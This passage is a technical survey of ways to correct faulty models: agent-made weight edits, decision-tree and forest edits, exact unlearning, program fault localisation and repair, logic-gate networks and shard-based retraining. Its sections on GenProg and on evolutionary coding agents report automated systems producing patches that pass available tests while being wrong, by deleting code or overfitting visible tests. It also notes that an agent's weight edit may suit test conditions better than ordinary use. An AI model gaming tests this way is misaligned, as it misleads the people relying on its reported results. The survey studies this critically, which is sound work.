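Takehi and colleagues had started this line of work earlier in November 2026 with a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which some agents could also test their edits. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), one agent fixed a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. Another edited 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% and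 improved its ability to follow instructions.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite an outside analysis of the maths result, which found that the edit stopped the model from getting stuck in loops but did not improve its mathematics. The analysis also found that the gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings. A tiny edit can evidently unblock an ability the model already had. But an agent that can run the model may also find its edit by trial and error, and such an edit could work better under the test conditions than in ordinary use.

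*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a set of 42 tasks that limits how often agents can run the model and lowers their scores for damaging its other abilities. In its tests, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 out of 1 on the repair tasks. When the task was to repair a language model, no agent came close to matching a fix found with gradients. The three Claude models also did no better than chance at judging whether a requested repair was possible.

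### Does the chosen set contain a fix?

For a single layer, a calculation can partly answer that question. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, considers an edit to one layer that leaves all earlier layers unchanged. Record the activations that enter the layer, with one row per example and an extra column of ones for the bias, and call this matrix Φ. Let Y hold the outputs that the layer should produce. Then

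smallest possible squared error = ‖(I − Π)Y‖²

where Π projects onto the columns of Φ. Everything in the formula comes from forward passes and least squares.

Suppose a van and an ambulance produce identical activations at the input to the layer being searched, and the layer should output 0 for the van and 1 for the ambulance. Its lowest possible total squared error is 0.5, which it reaches by outputting 0.5 for both. Searching that layer for longer can't reduce the error, because the correction has to start in an earlier layer.

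When the activations differ, a squared error above zero doesn't rule out a fix, since a classifier only needs the right class to score highest. An error of zero doesn't show that the fix is real either, because a layer with 512 inputs can usually fit 500 examples exactly, even if their labels are random. Larger sets of weights are more likely to contain a real fix, but they also make it easier to memorise the examples, much as an automatic patch to a program can pass the tests without being right.

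No rule gives the best number of weights to search over. In one of Nakagawa and colleagues' experiments, a search over 32 weights caused fewer new errors than searches over 16, 53 or 76. Someone repairing a model can start with a small set, enlarge it if no candidate repair fixes the fault, and compare the results on examples not used in the search.

Nearly all the counts of fixed and broken answers come from image classifiers with real-valued weights and at most a few dozen classes. In such a network, the weights that produce a wrong label are easy to find in the last layer. A language model uses its last matrix for every word it writes, and no single output corresponds to a habit such as flattery. Searching fewer weights may not be faster there either, since restricting MeZO to a small adapter hardly sped it up. Searching a handful of weights is therefore a reasonable first attempt on a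 small classifier, but on a language model it makes sense mainly when tests have already traced the fault to one component.

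## How are decision trees and learned programs corrected?

The smallest change to a decision tree or program is usually discrete, such as a new test in the tree or a different line of code, because neither has weight matrices that a search can adjust slightly. But a corrector can often read what each part does and work out which inputs a change will affect before making it.

### Changing one leaf of a tree

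Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree for loan applications has a leaf that rejects everyone who earns over 50,000 and has been in their current job for less than a year. This is right for most of them but wrong for the self-employed.

The corrector can replace the leaf with a test for self-employment and two leaves, one that accepts and one that rejects, because changing the original leaf's answer would accept everyone who reaches it. Applicants who reach any other leaf get the same answer as before, which anyone can confirm by reading the tree.

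Correcting a decision by editing leaves is harder in a random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees. In a forest of 100 trees, changing one leaf from 0 to 1 raises the average by only 0.01. Moving an applicant's score from 0.3 to above 0.5 requires changing leaves in more than 20 trees, and each of those leaves covers a different group of people. It is easier to handle the self-employed applicants with a separate rule, applied before the forest.

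### Removing a training example from a forest

An operator may need to delete training examples because they caused a fault or because a customer has the right to have their record removed. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduced DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests for such cases. Deleting an example from a DaRE forest is exactly equivalent to retraining without it. Because training involves random choices, this means that each possible forest is as likely after deletion as after retraining. Certified removal, which doesn't work for integer networks, is designed only to approximate this.

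A tree-building program chooses each test by how well it separates the classes. A common measure is the Gini index, where lower is better:

Gini index = sum over both groups of (group's share of examples) × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²)

Here p is the share of the group that belongs to the first class. The index is zero if each group contains only one class.

For example, suppose ten past borrowers reach a node, of whom five repaid and five defaulted. The program is choosing between two tests.

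| Test | Answer is yes | Answer is no | Gini index | After deleting borrower A | After deleting borrower B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment before? | 3 defaulted | 2 defaulted, 5 repaid | 0.286 | 0.317 | 0.296 |
| Income below 30,000? | 4 defaulted, 1 repaid | 1 defaulted, 4 repaid | 0.320 | 0.344 | 0.178 |

The program picks missed payments as the test for this node. Borrower A had missed a payment, had a low income and defaulted. Removing A from the data leaves missed payments as the better test, so the node stays as it is. Borrower B was the only low-income borrower who repaid. If B is removed instead, income becomes the better test, and the program has to rebuild this part of the tree.

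All the numbers in the table come from four counts per test: how many examples there are, how many of them repaid, and the same two figures for the "yes" group. DaRE stores these counts at each node, so it never has to go back through the data to recompute the index. To delete an example, it follows that example's path down the tree:

1. Subtract the example from the counts at the node and recompute the index for each stored test.
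2. If the current test is still the best, move on to the next node on the path.
3. If another test is now better, rebuild everything below this node, using the training examples stored in its leaves.
4. If the path reaches a leaf without any rebuilding, update the leaf's answer and stop.

To save more time, each node considers only a few randomly chosen cutoffs per attribute, usually between 5 and 25. Rebuilds near the top are slowest because most of the data passes through there, so the top few layers can use completely random tests, which need replacing only if a deletion leaves one side empty.

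Brophy and Lowd compared DaRE with retraining on 14 datasets. Without random layers, DaRE deleted an average of 257 examples in the time it took to retrain once, though the figure ranged from 6 to 12,232. The average dropped to 52 when they picked the examples that forced the most rebuilding. The average for ordinary deletions was 1,272 when they used random layers and allowed up to 1% more error. On a dataset of 11 million particle collisions, retraining took 1.3 hours and deleting one example took 0.28 seconds.

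The main drawback is memory. Data and forest together took up 6 to 26 times as much space as with an ordinary forest, and the forest for the particle collisions grew from 1.3 to 44 gigabytes. The owner also has to build the forest this way from the start and keep the training data.

Exact deletion can change a model's behaviour substantially. In the example, applicants with a low income and no missed payments used to fall into a group where five of seven had repaid. Deleting borrower B moves them into a group where all four defaulted. If both groups are leaves, every such applicant goes from accepted to rejected. Retraining would have done the same, so the deletion is correct, but the owner may not want the result.

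Fast deletion also helps the owner find the cause of a fault. The owner can delete a suspect example, check whether the fault disappears, and put the example back if it doesn't. Deleting 1,000 suspects at 0.28 seconds each takes about five minutes, plus the time to restore them. If an example has the wrong label, the owner can delete it and add it again with the right one, since the method handles additions too.

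### Finding the faulty line in a program

Someone repairing a program usually has a set of tests, some of which fail. Spectrum-based fault localisation records which lines run in each test and looks for lines that run mostly in the failing ones.

Take a three-line program that calculates a delivery fee:

```
fee = 2
if weight > 10:  fee = 6
if express:      fee = fee + 2
```

Express delivery should double the fee, so the last line should read `fee = fee * 2`. Five tests cover a light standard parcel, two heavy standard parcels, a light express parcel and a heavy express parcel. Only the heavy express test fails, because the program computes a fee of 8 instead of 12. The light express test passes despite the bug because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4.

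The Ochiai score, which Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, took from molecular biology, ranks the lines:

score = failing tests that run the line / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line)

In the table, lines 2 and 3 count as running only when their condition is true.

| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
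|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Line 3 correctly ranks first, even though one test that ran it passed. But the ranking depends on the tests. If the set included only one heavy standard parcel, lines 2 and 3 would tie.

In tests on 120 faulty versions of seven small programs, Abreu and colleagues found that a programmer working down the ranking would still have to read about 20% of the code on average. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of ranking on 357 real faults from Java projects averaging 138,000 lines. The ranking put about 44% of the faults in its top ten, which is a good result for a method that uses only counts.

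The Ochiai score measures correlation without changing the program. Predicate switching, another method in the same comparison, is closer to activation patching. It reruns a failing test and reverses the outcome of one condition at a time to see whether the test then passes. Counting which lines ran was the best single method, but combining it with the others tripled the number of faults ranked first.

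Many tests make several checks and stop at the first one that fails, which can completely hide a fault in the code that would have run next. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out that this code gets a score of zero if no other test reaches it.

### Searching for a patch

GenProg, an early repair tool, went on to fix the fault automatically. As Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, described it in 2012, each candidate is a patch, a short list of edits to the original program. GenProg creates random patches and then repeats these steps:

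1. Apply each patch and run the program on all the failing tests and a sample of the passing ones. A failing test that now passes counts twice as much as one that passed before.
2. Select the patches with the best scores and combine them in pairs by mixing their edits.
3. Add a random edit to each patch. It deletes a statement, inserts another before it, or replaces it.
4. Stop when a patch makes the program pass every test.

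GenProg chooses where to edit by a crude form of fault localisation. It is ten times as likely to pick a statement that runs only in failing tests as one that runs in both failing and passing tests, and it ignores statements that no test runs. It can insert only copies of statements from elsewhere in the program, so it could not add `fee = fee * 2` to the delivery program, which does not contain that statement.

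Le Goues and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. They reported that it fixed 55 of them, at an average of 96 minutes and $7.32 in computing fees per repair.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 reported repairs, no patch gave the right output even on the tests used to find the patches. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, so a delivery program that charged nothing would pass them.

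Of the 110 patches that did pass their tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or making a function exit early. Some removed useful features or opened security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for 3 of the bugs, one more than GenProg did.

They then reran GenProg with better tests on the bugs it had patched wrongly, and it found no patches. This may be because most of the bugs had a single failing test. A patch that nearly fixes such a bug scores no better than one that does nothing, so the search has nothing to guide it. The threshold neuron causes the same problem for gradient descent. GenProg's edits may also have been unable to produce a correct patch. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those.

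The problem occurred in Java programs as well as C programs. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) cites a separate study that tested GenProg and two other tools on Java programs and found that only 8 of 42 patches checked by hand were clearly correct.

Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how well patches work on tests that were not used to find them. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs, written by students in a beginners' course, and had two independent sets of tests for each program. GenProg searched for a patch that passed every test in the first set, and the researchers then ran the patch on the second. The median patch passed only 75% of the second set.

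Programs that had passed most tests before the repair tended to be worse after it, because a careless patch to a program with few faults can break more than it fixes. The same risk applies to deployed systems, which are usually right most of the time. Tests with better coverage led to better patches, and tests written by the instructor worked better than automatically generated ones. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, about as badly as the tools did.

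### When reading can replace testing

A person who reads the delivery program can fix it by changing one character, and can prove what the change does. Line 3 changes the fee only when `express` is true, so the edit cannot affect the fee for standard parcels. For express parcels, the new line doubles whatever fee the first two lines set. This proof covers every possible weight, which no set of tests could do.

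Automatic tools can also produce patches with a guarantee if the program comes with a specification, a formal statement of what it should do. Qi and colleagues mention AutoFix-E, which relies on conditions that programmers write into Eiffel code. Such conditions are rare in most other languages. In 2014, Smith and colleagues found that only 43 of 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian software collection used the most popular library for writing these conditions.

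Reading a program is less helpful when many parts of it share a line. If a shop used the same rounding function for fees, taxes and refunds, changing it to correct the fees would also change the taxes and refunds. But the corrector can find every place that calls the function and write a separate version for the fees.

### Programs that language models write and search for

Language models have removed one of GenProg's main limitations. Given the code, the failing test and a description of the bug, they can write a new line, such as `fee = fee * 2`, instead of copying an old one. But a patch from any source can pass the available tests and still be wrong.

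Language models can also produce whole programs by search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. The language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, which works similarly. Like evolution strategies, the search needs no derivatives of the score, but it produces source code instead of a list of weights.

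A learned program is much easier to correct when people can read its code. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) says one advantage of the rule is that people can read and debug it. If it mishandled one type of job, an engineer could add a line for that type.

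Some evolved programs are more complicated. *AlphaEvolve* shows all the changes that the search made to a program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. The changes took 15 rounds of edits and added about 150 lines. Most of the new parts have helpful names and comments, but nothing explains why a particular constant has its value. According to one comment, the code slightly increases a starting scale, but the code multiplies that scale by 0.2. The comment presumably describes an increase from an even smaller number in an earlier version.

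In this case, the corrector doesn't need to understand the program to trust its output. The evaluator rounds each number in a proposed multiplication method to a whole or half number, so exact arithmetic can confirm that the method is right. A mistake in the search program could waste time, but the check would still reject a wrong method.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches of this kind, using four open-source systems and five language models. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically 1.3 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.7 times as many numerical constants. Adjusting constants was the most common edit. A program with many tuned constants is harder to correct by reading, because the constants begin to resemble weights.

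The searches also overfitted, much as GenProg did. Ten of the tasks were programming contest problems with hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems on which Pelleriti and colleagues checked them. On one problem, a system raised its score on the visible tests while its rating on the hidden ones fell by 1,610 points, and another system gained 1,606 points.

According to the records, the best program was typically only six generations from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Anyone who has kept the history can therefore find the edit that introduced a fault by testing a few versions, and then read that edit.

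### Networks of logic gates

Logic-gate networks fall between programs and neural networks. Each unit is a gate that takes two bits and outputs one. There are only 16 possible gates, including AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one is. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) stresses that these networks have no weights, and describes training them with up to 5 million parameters. They can classify small images very efficiently.

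The finished network has no gradient, but training uses one. *LILogic Net* (2025) explains that the trainer replaces bits with numbers between 0 and 1 and gates with smooth formulas. For example, AND becomes a × b, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Each unit starts as a blend of all 16 gates, and gradient descent adjusts the proportions. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share, a step that *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) calls discretisation.

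An owner who has kept the smooth version can correct it by gradient descent and discretise it again. But discretising can erase the correction, as rounding can with integer weights. Suppose a unit is 60% AND and 30% XOR, and the correction changes these shares to 50% and 40%. The unit still becomes an AND gate when discretised, so its behaviour doesn't change.

There seems to be no established method for editing the finished network directly, as research has concentrated on training, but the network's structure suggests one. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses units that each take six inputs and look up their output in a table with one entry for each of the 64 possible input combinations. Two layers of 2,000 such units recognised handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. The tables contain 256,000 entries in total, but any one image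 uses only 4,000, one per unit.

If the network misreads an image, any fix that changes a single entry must therefore change one of those 4,000. The corrector can flip each one in turn and rerun the network, which takes 4,000 forward passes. Recording which entries are used by the images the network reads correctly would then show which of those images each fix could affect. If none of them use an entry, flipping it can't affect any of them. This procedure applies fault localisation to table entries instead of lines of code.

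Such an edit could still be a poor repair. If 60,000 images were spread evenly over a unit's 64 entries, about 940 would use each entry, so entries that only the misread image uses may be rare. Changing an entry rare enough to be safe may fix only that image, not similar ones. Nobody can tell by reading what a combination of six bits in the second layer stands for. The corrector can count the side effects on known images but can't predict them for new ones.

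### What makes an edit precise

The table compares the smallest possible edit in each type of system.

| System | Smallest edit | Inputs that the edit can affect | Can a reader tell what the part does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | One leaf | Those that reach the leaf | Yes |
| Forest of 100 trees | One leaf in one tree | Those that reach the leaf, by at most 1% of the score range | Only within that tree |
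| Readable program | One line | Those that run the line | Usually |
| Network of lookup tables | One table entry | Those that select the entry | Rarely |
| Integer neural network | One weight, by one step | All those that give the weight a nonzero activation | Rarely |

All five systems change in steps, at least in these edits, but some can be corrected much more precisely than others. A tree or a program has conditions that a person can read, and these keep most inputs from reaching any given part. In an integer network, by contrast, nearly every input passes through most of the weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours.

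Programs that contain continuous numbers can also be edited precisely. If the delivery program charged 0.35 per kilogram for heavy parcels, anyone could correct that rate without affecting light parcels, even though the rate could take any value and the fee would have a derivative with respect to it. Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, consisted of discrete logic cells, but some of them influenced its behavior through physical effects that no wiring diagram showed.

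How precisely someone can correct a system therefore depends less on access to gradients than on whether each part has its own job and whether a person can tell what that job is. Rewarding only a high score during the search does nothing to encourage such parts, so an owner who expects to make corrections should constrain the search from the start, for example by limiting the program's length or number of constants.

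## When is retraining the better fix, and what does it cost?

To retrain, the owner discards the faulty model, removes the cause of the fault (usually by changing the training data) and runs the whole training procedure again. This works for any kind of model, with or without a gradient. But it takes far more compute than an edit, and the owner must still have the data.

### What retraining gains and loses

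Retraining guarantees that deleted data has no influence on the new model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe this as a certificate of removal for the person whose data it was. Nobody has to test for hidden traces of the data by rounding the weights or relearning. The model may still learn the same facts from other examples.

Retraining also removes old patches, which can do serious damage as they accumulate. In one case, 100 successive ROME edits left a reasoning model unable to solve maths problems.

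Retraining can introduce new faults. Neural network training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so even a second run on the same data gives a different model. When Tokui and colleagues retrained image classifiers, for example, the new versions misclassified images that the old ones had classified correctly. The owner therefore has to repeat every test the old model passed, whereas changing one leaf of a decision tree leaves most earlier results valid.

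Retraining does not help if the cause of the fault is still there. If a classifier mistakes striped vans for ambulances because its training set has no striped vans, retraining it on the same pictures will probably produce the same mistake.

### Retraining one shard at a time

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost of deletion with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The owner has to set it up before training the model:

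1. Divide the training data at random into equal parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and share nothing between the models.
3. To answer a question, run all the models and take a majority vote.
4. To delete an example, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

With 20 shards, deleting one example means retraining on a twentieth of the data. The deletion is exact because the other 19 models never saw the example. Sharding works with any training method, so the models could be decision trees or integer networks trained by evolution strategies (ES).

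Saved checkpoints reduce the work further. The owner divides each shard into slices, trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on the first three, and saves the model before adding each slice. If the deleted example was in slice 30, training resumes from the model saved just before slice 30. With R slices, the average share of the shard's training that the owner has to repeat is

2/3 + 1/(3R)

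Slicing never reduces the average retraining per deletion below two thirds of what it would be without slices, because the last stages use the most data and nearly every deletion repeats them. With 50 slices the fraction is 0.673, so one deletion takes about 3.4% of a full retraining instead of 5%. To get this reduction, the owner has to keep 1,000 saved models.

Slicing requires a training method that can continue from an earlier state, as gradient descent and ES can. A new slice of data may change the first test in a decision tree, so the tree has to be rebuilt from the top. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) therefore recommends sharding but not slicing for trees, though DaRE forests allow exact deletion without either.

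Owners may also collect deletion requests and process them together. With S shards and K requests, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The table compares this share with the results Bourtoule and colleagues reported for 20 shards and 50 slices. The Purchase dataset contains shopping records, SVHN has photographs of house numbers, and the other two datasets have photographs of many kinds of objects.

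| Dataset | Requests | Shards to retrain (expected) | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 19% | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| Purchase | 8 | 34% | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN | 18 | 60% | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 39 | 86% | 1.36× | 19.5 |

The speed-up depends mostly on the number of requests. Above about three requests per shard, nearly every shard needs retraining and the advantage disappears.

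Sharding lowers accuracy because each model sees too few examples of each class. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so each of 20 shards has only about 64 per class, while each SVHN shard has about 3,000. Starting from a pretrained network helps a lot. With a network pretrained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 split into 10 shards, the loss was about 4 points. But only the CIFAR-100 pictures are sharded, so deleting an ImageNet picture would mean retraining everything.

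SISA also limits off-target changes, because only close votes can change when one model is retrained. If the models vote 15 to 5 between two answers, retraining one model can't change the result. However, each answer takes 20 forward passes instead of one. *SoK* describes later versions that divide the data more cleverly or retrain only small adapters.

### Subtracting an example from a total

Some models use only a few totals computed from their training data. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) showed how to delete examples from such models by subtraction. For example, a spam filter may count how many spam emails contain each word. If 300 of 1,000 spam emails contain the word "free" and the owner deletes one of those 300, the new figures are 299 and 999, exactly what retraining would give.

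Cao and Yang tested this on their own version of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining it to forget one polluted sample took over a day, while subtracting the sample's contribution took less than a second. The method doesn't work for neural networks, because each example's contribution to a training step depends on the current weights, which earlier examples have already changed.

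An owner who has kept neither the data nor the totals may be unable to delete anything exactly. Suppose a lender's program approves anyone who earns at least as much as the lowest-earning borrower who repaid. The borrowers who repaid earned 22,000, 25,000 and 31,000, and the program stores only the cutoff, 22,000. If the borrower who earned 22,000 asks for deletion, the cutoff should rise to 25,000, but that number is no longer available. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that simple threshold learners may have to remember their entire dataset to handle every possible deletion request. Gradient access would not help, because the missing information isn't in the model.

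### Counting the cost in forward passes

A gradient step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An ES step takes one forward pass per copy of the model, so with 30 copies and the same data it takes about ten times as much compute.

The gap is much smaller when the alternative is reinforcement learning, which also needs many trial outputs. GRPO generates a group of replies to each prompt, then runs a gradient step on all of them. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO using groups of 8 and 30. In the table, generating a reply counts as one forward pass because it takes about the same arithmetic, although it is slower in practice.

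| Training step | Forward passes per example or prompt |
|---|---|
| MeZO | 2 |
| Ordinary gradient step | 3 |
| ES with 30 copies | 30 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | 8 + 24 = 32 |
| GRPO with groups of 30 | 30 + 90 = 120 |

Total compute also depends on the number of steps. Abdi and colleagues used the same batch size and number of replies for ES and GRPO, and the two methods took a similar number of steps to reach their best accuracy on every task except the number puzzle Countdown. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, however, ES used about 3.7 times as much compute.

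Memory also affects how much GPU time each method needs. Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and gradient fine-tuning for 625, which is about 21 times as many forward passes if the batches are the same size. Yet for a 30-billion-parameter model, MeZO used only half as many GPU-hours, probably because backpropagation needs so much memory that the model has to be spread over more GPUs. Memory also matters when comparing ES with reinforcement learning. On a single GPU, Sarkar and colleagues could generate 1,024 replies at once with EGGROLL, their fast form of ES, but only 64 with GRPO. In the same amount of time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%.

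The number of copies needed depends partly on the score. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that fine-tuning has worked with a population of 1 when the score was based on the model's probabilities, while right-or-wrong scores have often needed about 30. They attribute much of this difference to how the scores are designed and normalised. With two copies, right-or-wrong scores often tie, which gives no update. When they don't tie, normalising by their standard deviation always gives +1 and −1, so the step is the same size however small the difference in scores.

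Training from scratch takes far more compute by search than by gradient descent. In the largest run by Sarkar and colleagues, each search step took about 22,000 times as much compute as a step of training the Transformer by gradient descent, even though each of the 1,048,576 copies read only one sequence of text and the Transformer read 16. If each copy had also read 16, the ratio would have been about 350,000. The search used only about 180 times as many GPU-hours, probably because a batch of 16 sequences leaves most of a graphics card idle and 8-bit integer arithmetic is faster. At that ratio, retraining just one of 20 shards by search would still take about nine times as many GPU-hours as training the whole Transformer by gradient descent.

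### Restoring earlier versions from random seeds

Search lets the owner store every version of the model in very little space. An ES update depends only on the random changes and their scores, and the owner can regenerate the random changes from seeds. A search with 300 steps and 30 copies produces 9,000 scores, and a single master seed can generate all the other seeds. At 2 bytes per score, the record takes 18 kilobytes. Saving all 300 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take 4.2 terabytes. MeZO stores only one number per step, but its runs are much longer, so a record of 20,000 steps takes about 40 kilobytes.

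The owner can restore the model as it was after step 120 by starting from the original weights and reapplying the first 120 updates, which takes no forward passes. Reapplying updates also helps locate a fault that appeared during the search. The owner tests the version from step 150, then the one from step 75 or 225, halving the range each time. If the fault persists once it appears, nine tests are enough to find the step that introduced it.

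With fractional weights, an exact replay may require the same machine and software, because rounding can differ between systems. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) replays logged gradient training of billion-parameter models and claims bit-for-bit equality only for the recorded hardware, software and settings. Integer addition gives the same result on any system, so integer models are easier to restore.

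The replay should still run forwards from the original weights. A weight already at the limit of 127 stays there when an update adds 1, so subtracting that update later would wrongly give 126. The replay also needs the full record. Xu and colleagues keep only the last 50 steps, which is enough to estimate recent rounding errors but not to rebuild the model from the start.

Records are less compact when the population is very large. Sarkar and colleagues test copies in pairs with opposite changes and record only which copy did better or whether they tied. They pack five results into each byte, mainly to reduce traffic between machines, but a step with 1,048,576 copies still produces about 105 kilobytes. A record of 47 steps is therefore larger than a saved copy of their integer language model, which takes 4.9 megabytes.

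### Why deleting scores is not exact unlearning

Even if the owner stored each example's contribution to every score, removing one example's contributions from this record and replaying the updates wouldn't give the same model as retraining without that example. The example also affected the weights at which all later scores were measured.

Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and example A pulls it towards 1 while example B pulls it towards 3. At each step, each example moves the weight by a quarter of its distance from that example's target. In the first step, A adds 0.25 and B adds 0.75, so the weight reaches 1. In the second step, A adds nothing, because the weight is already at A's target, and B adds 0.5.

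Removing B's contributions from the record leaves a weight of 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. But training on A alone would have given a weight of 0.25 after the first step and 0.44 after the second. A's second contribution was zero only because B had already moved the weight. ES estimates these contributions from scores, so it has the same problem.

To delete an example exactly, the owner has to restore the model from just before the example's first use, then continue training without it and measure new scores. If the example first appeared in step 200 of 300, this repeats about a third of the run. *Unlearning at Scale* warns that deleting many scattered examples can mean repeating almost the whole run.

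A seed record could replace the saved models that slicing requires, so the two methods would work well together. The owner would also have to erase the old record from the restored step onwards. Malladi and colleagues point out that the numbers in a MeZO record implicitly encode the training data, so keeping them could preserve traces of the deleted example.

### Choosing a remedy

If a fault is causing harm now, the owner should start with a run-time measure, such as a filter or a steering vector, even if a permanent fix will follow. Cao and Yang similarly point out that slow retraining leaves a polluted system open to attack for longer.

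If a law or contract requires that someone's data have no influence on the model, the owner needs to retrain it or use an equally exact form of deletion, because test results can't prove that the influence is gone. Otherwise, the choice of permanent fix depends most on how broad the fault is.

| Situation | Remedy | Time or compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is causing harm now | Run-time measure, then a permanent fix | Often minutes | The fault stays in the weights |
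| One fact, one rule or a well-defined body of text | Edit | Often seconds, as with GROM, but up to half an hour for a fact on a phone | Similar content changes too |
| A habit that a program can score | Search | Hours or days | Unrelated skills drift |
| Many unrelated faults, or many old patches | Full retraining | The whole training run | New faults, and all tests to repeat |
| Someone needs proof of deletion | Exact deletion, by retraining one shard if possible | About 3% to 5% of a full run for one request with 20 shards | Lower accuracy from sharding |

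An owner may need several of these remedies for the same fault. Suppose a chatbot recites a customer's home address, and the customer demands that the company delete it. The company can block the address with a filter within minutes and edit it out of the weights the same day. But it must retrain the model, or at least the part trained on the shard that contained the customer's records, before it can truthfully say that the data no longer influences the model.
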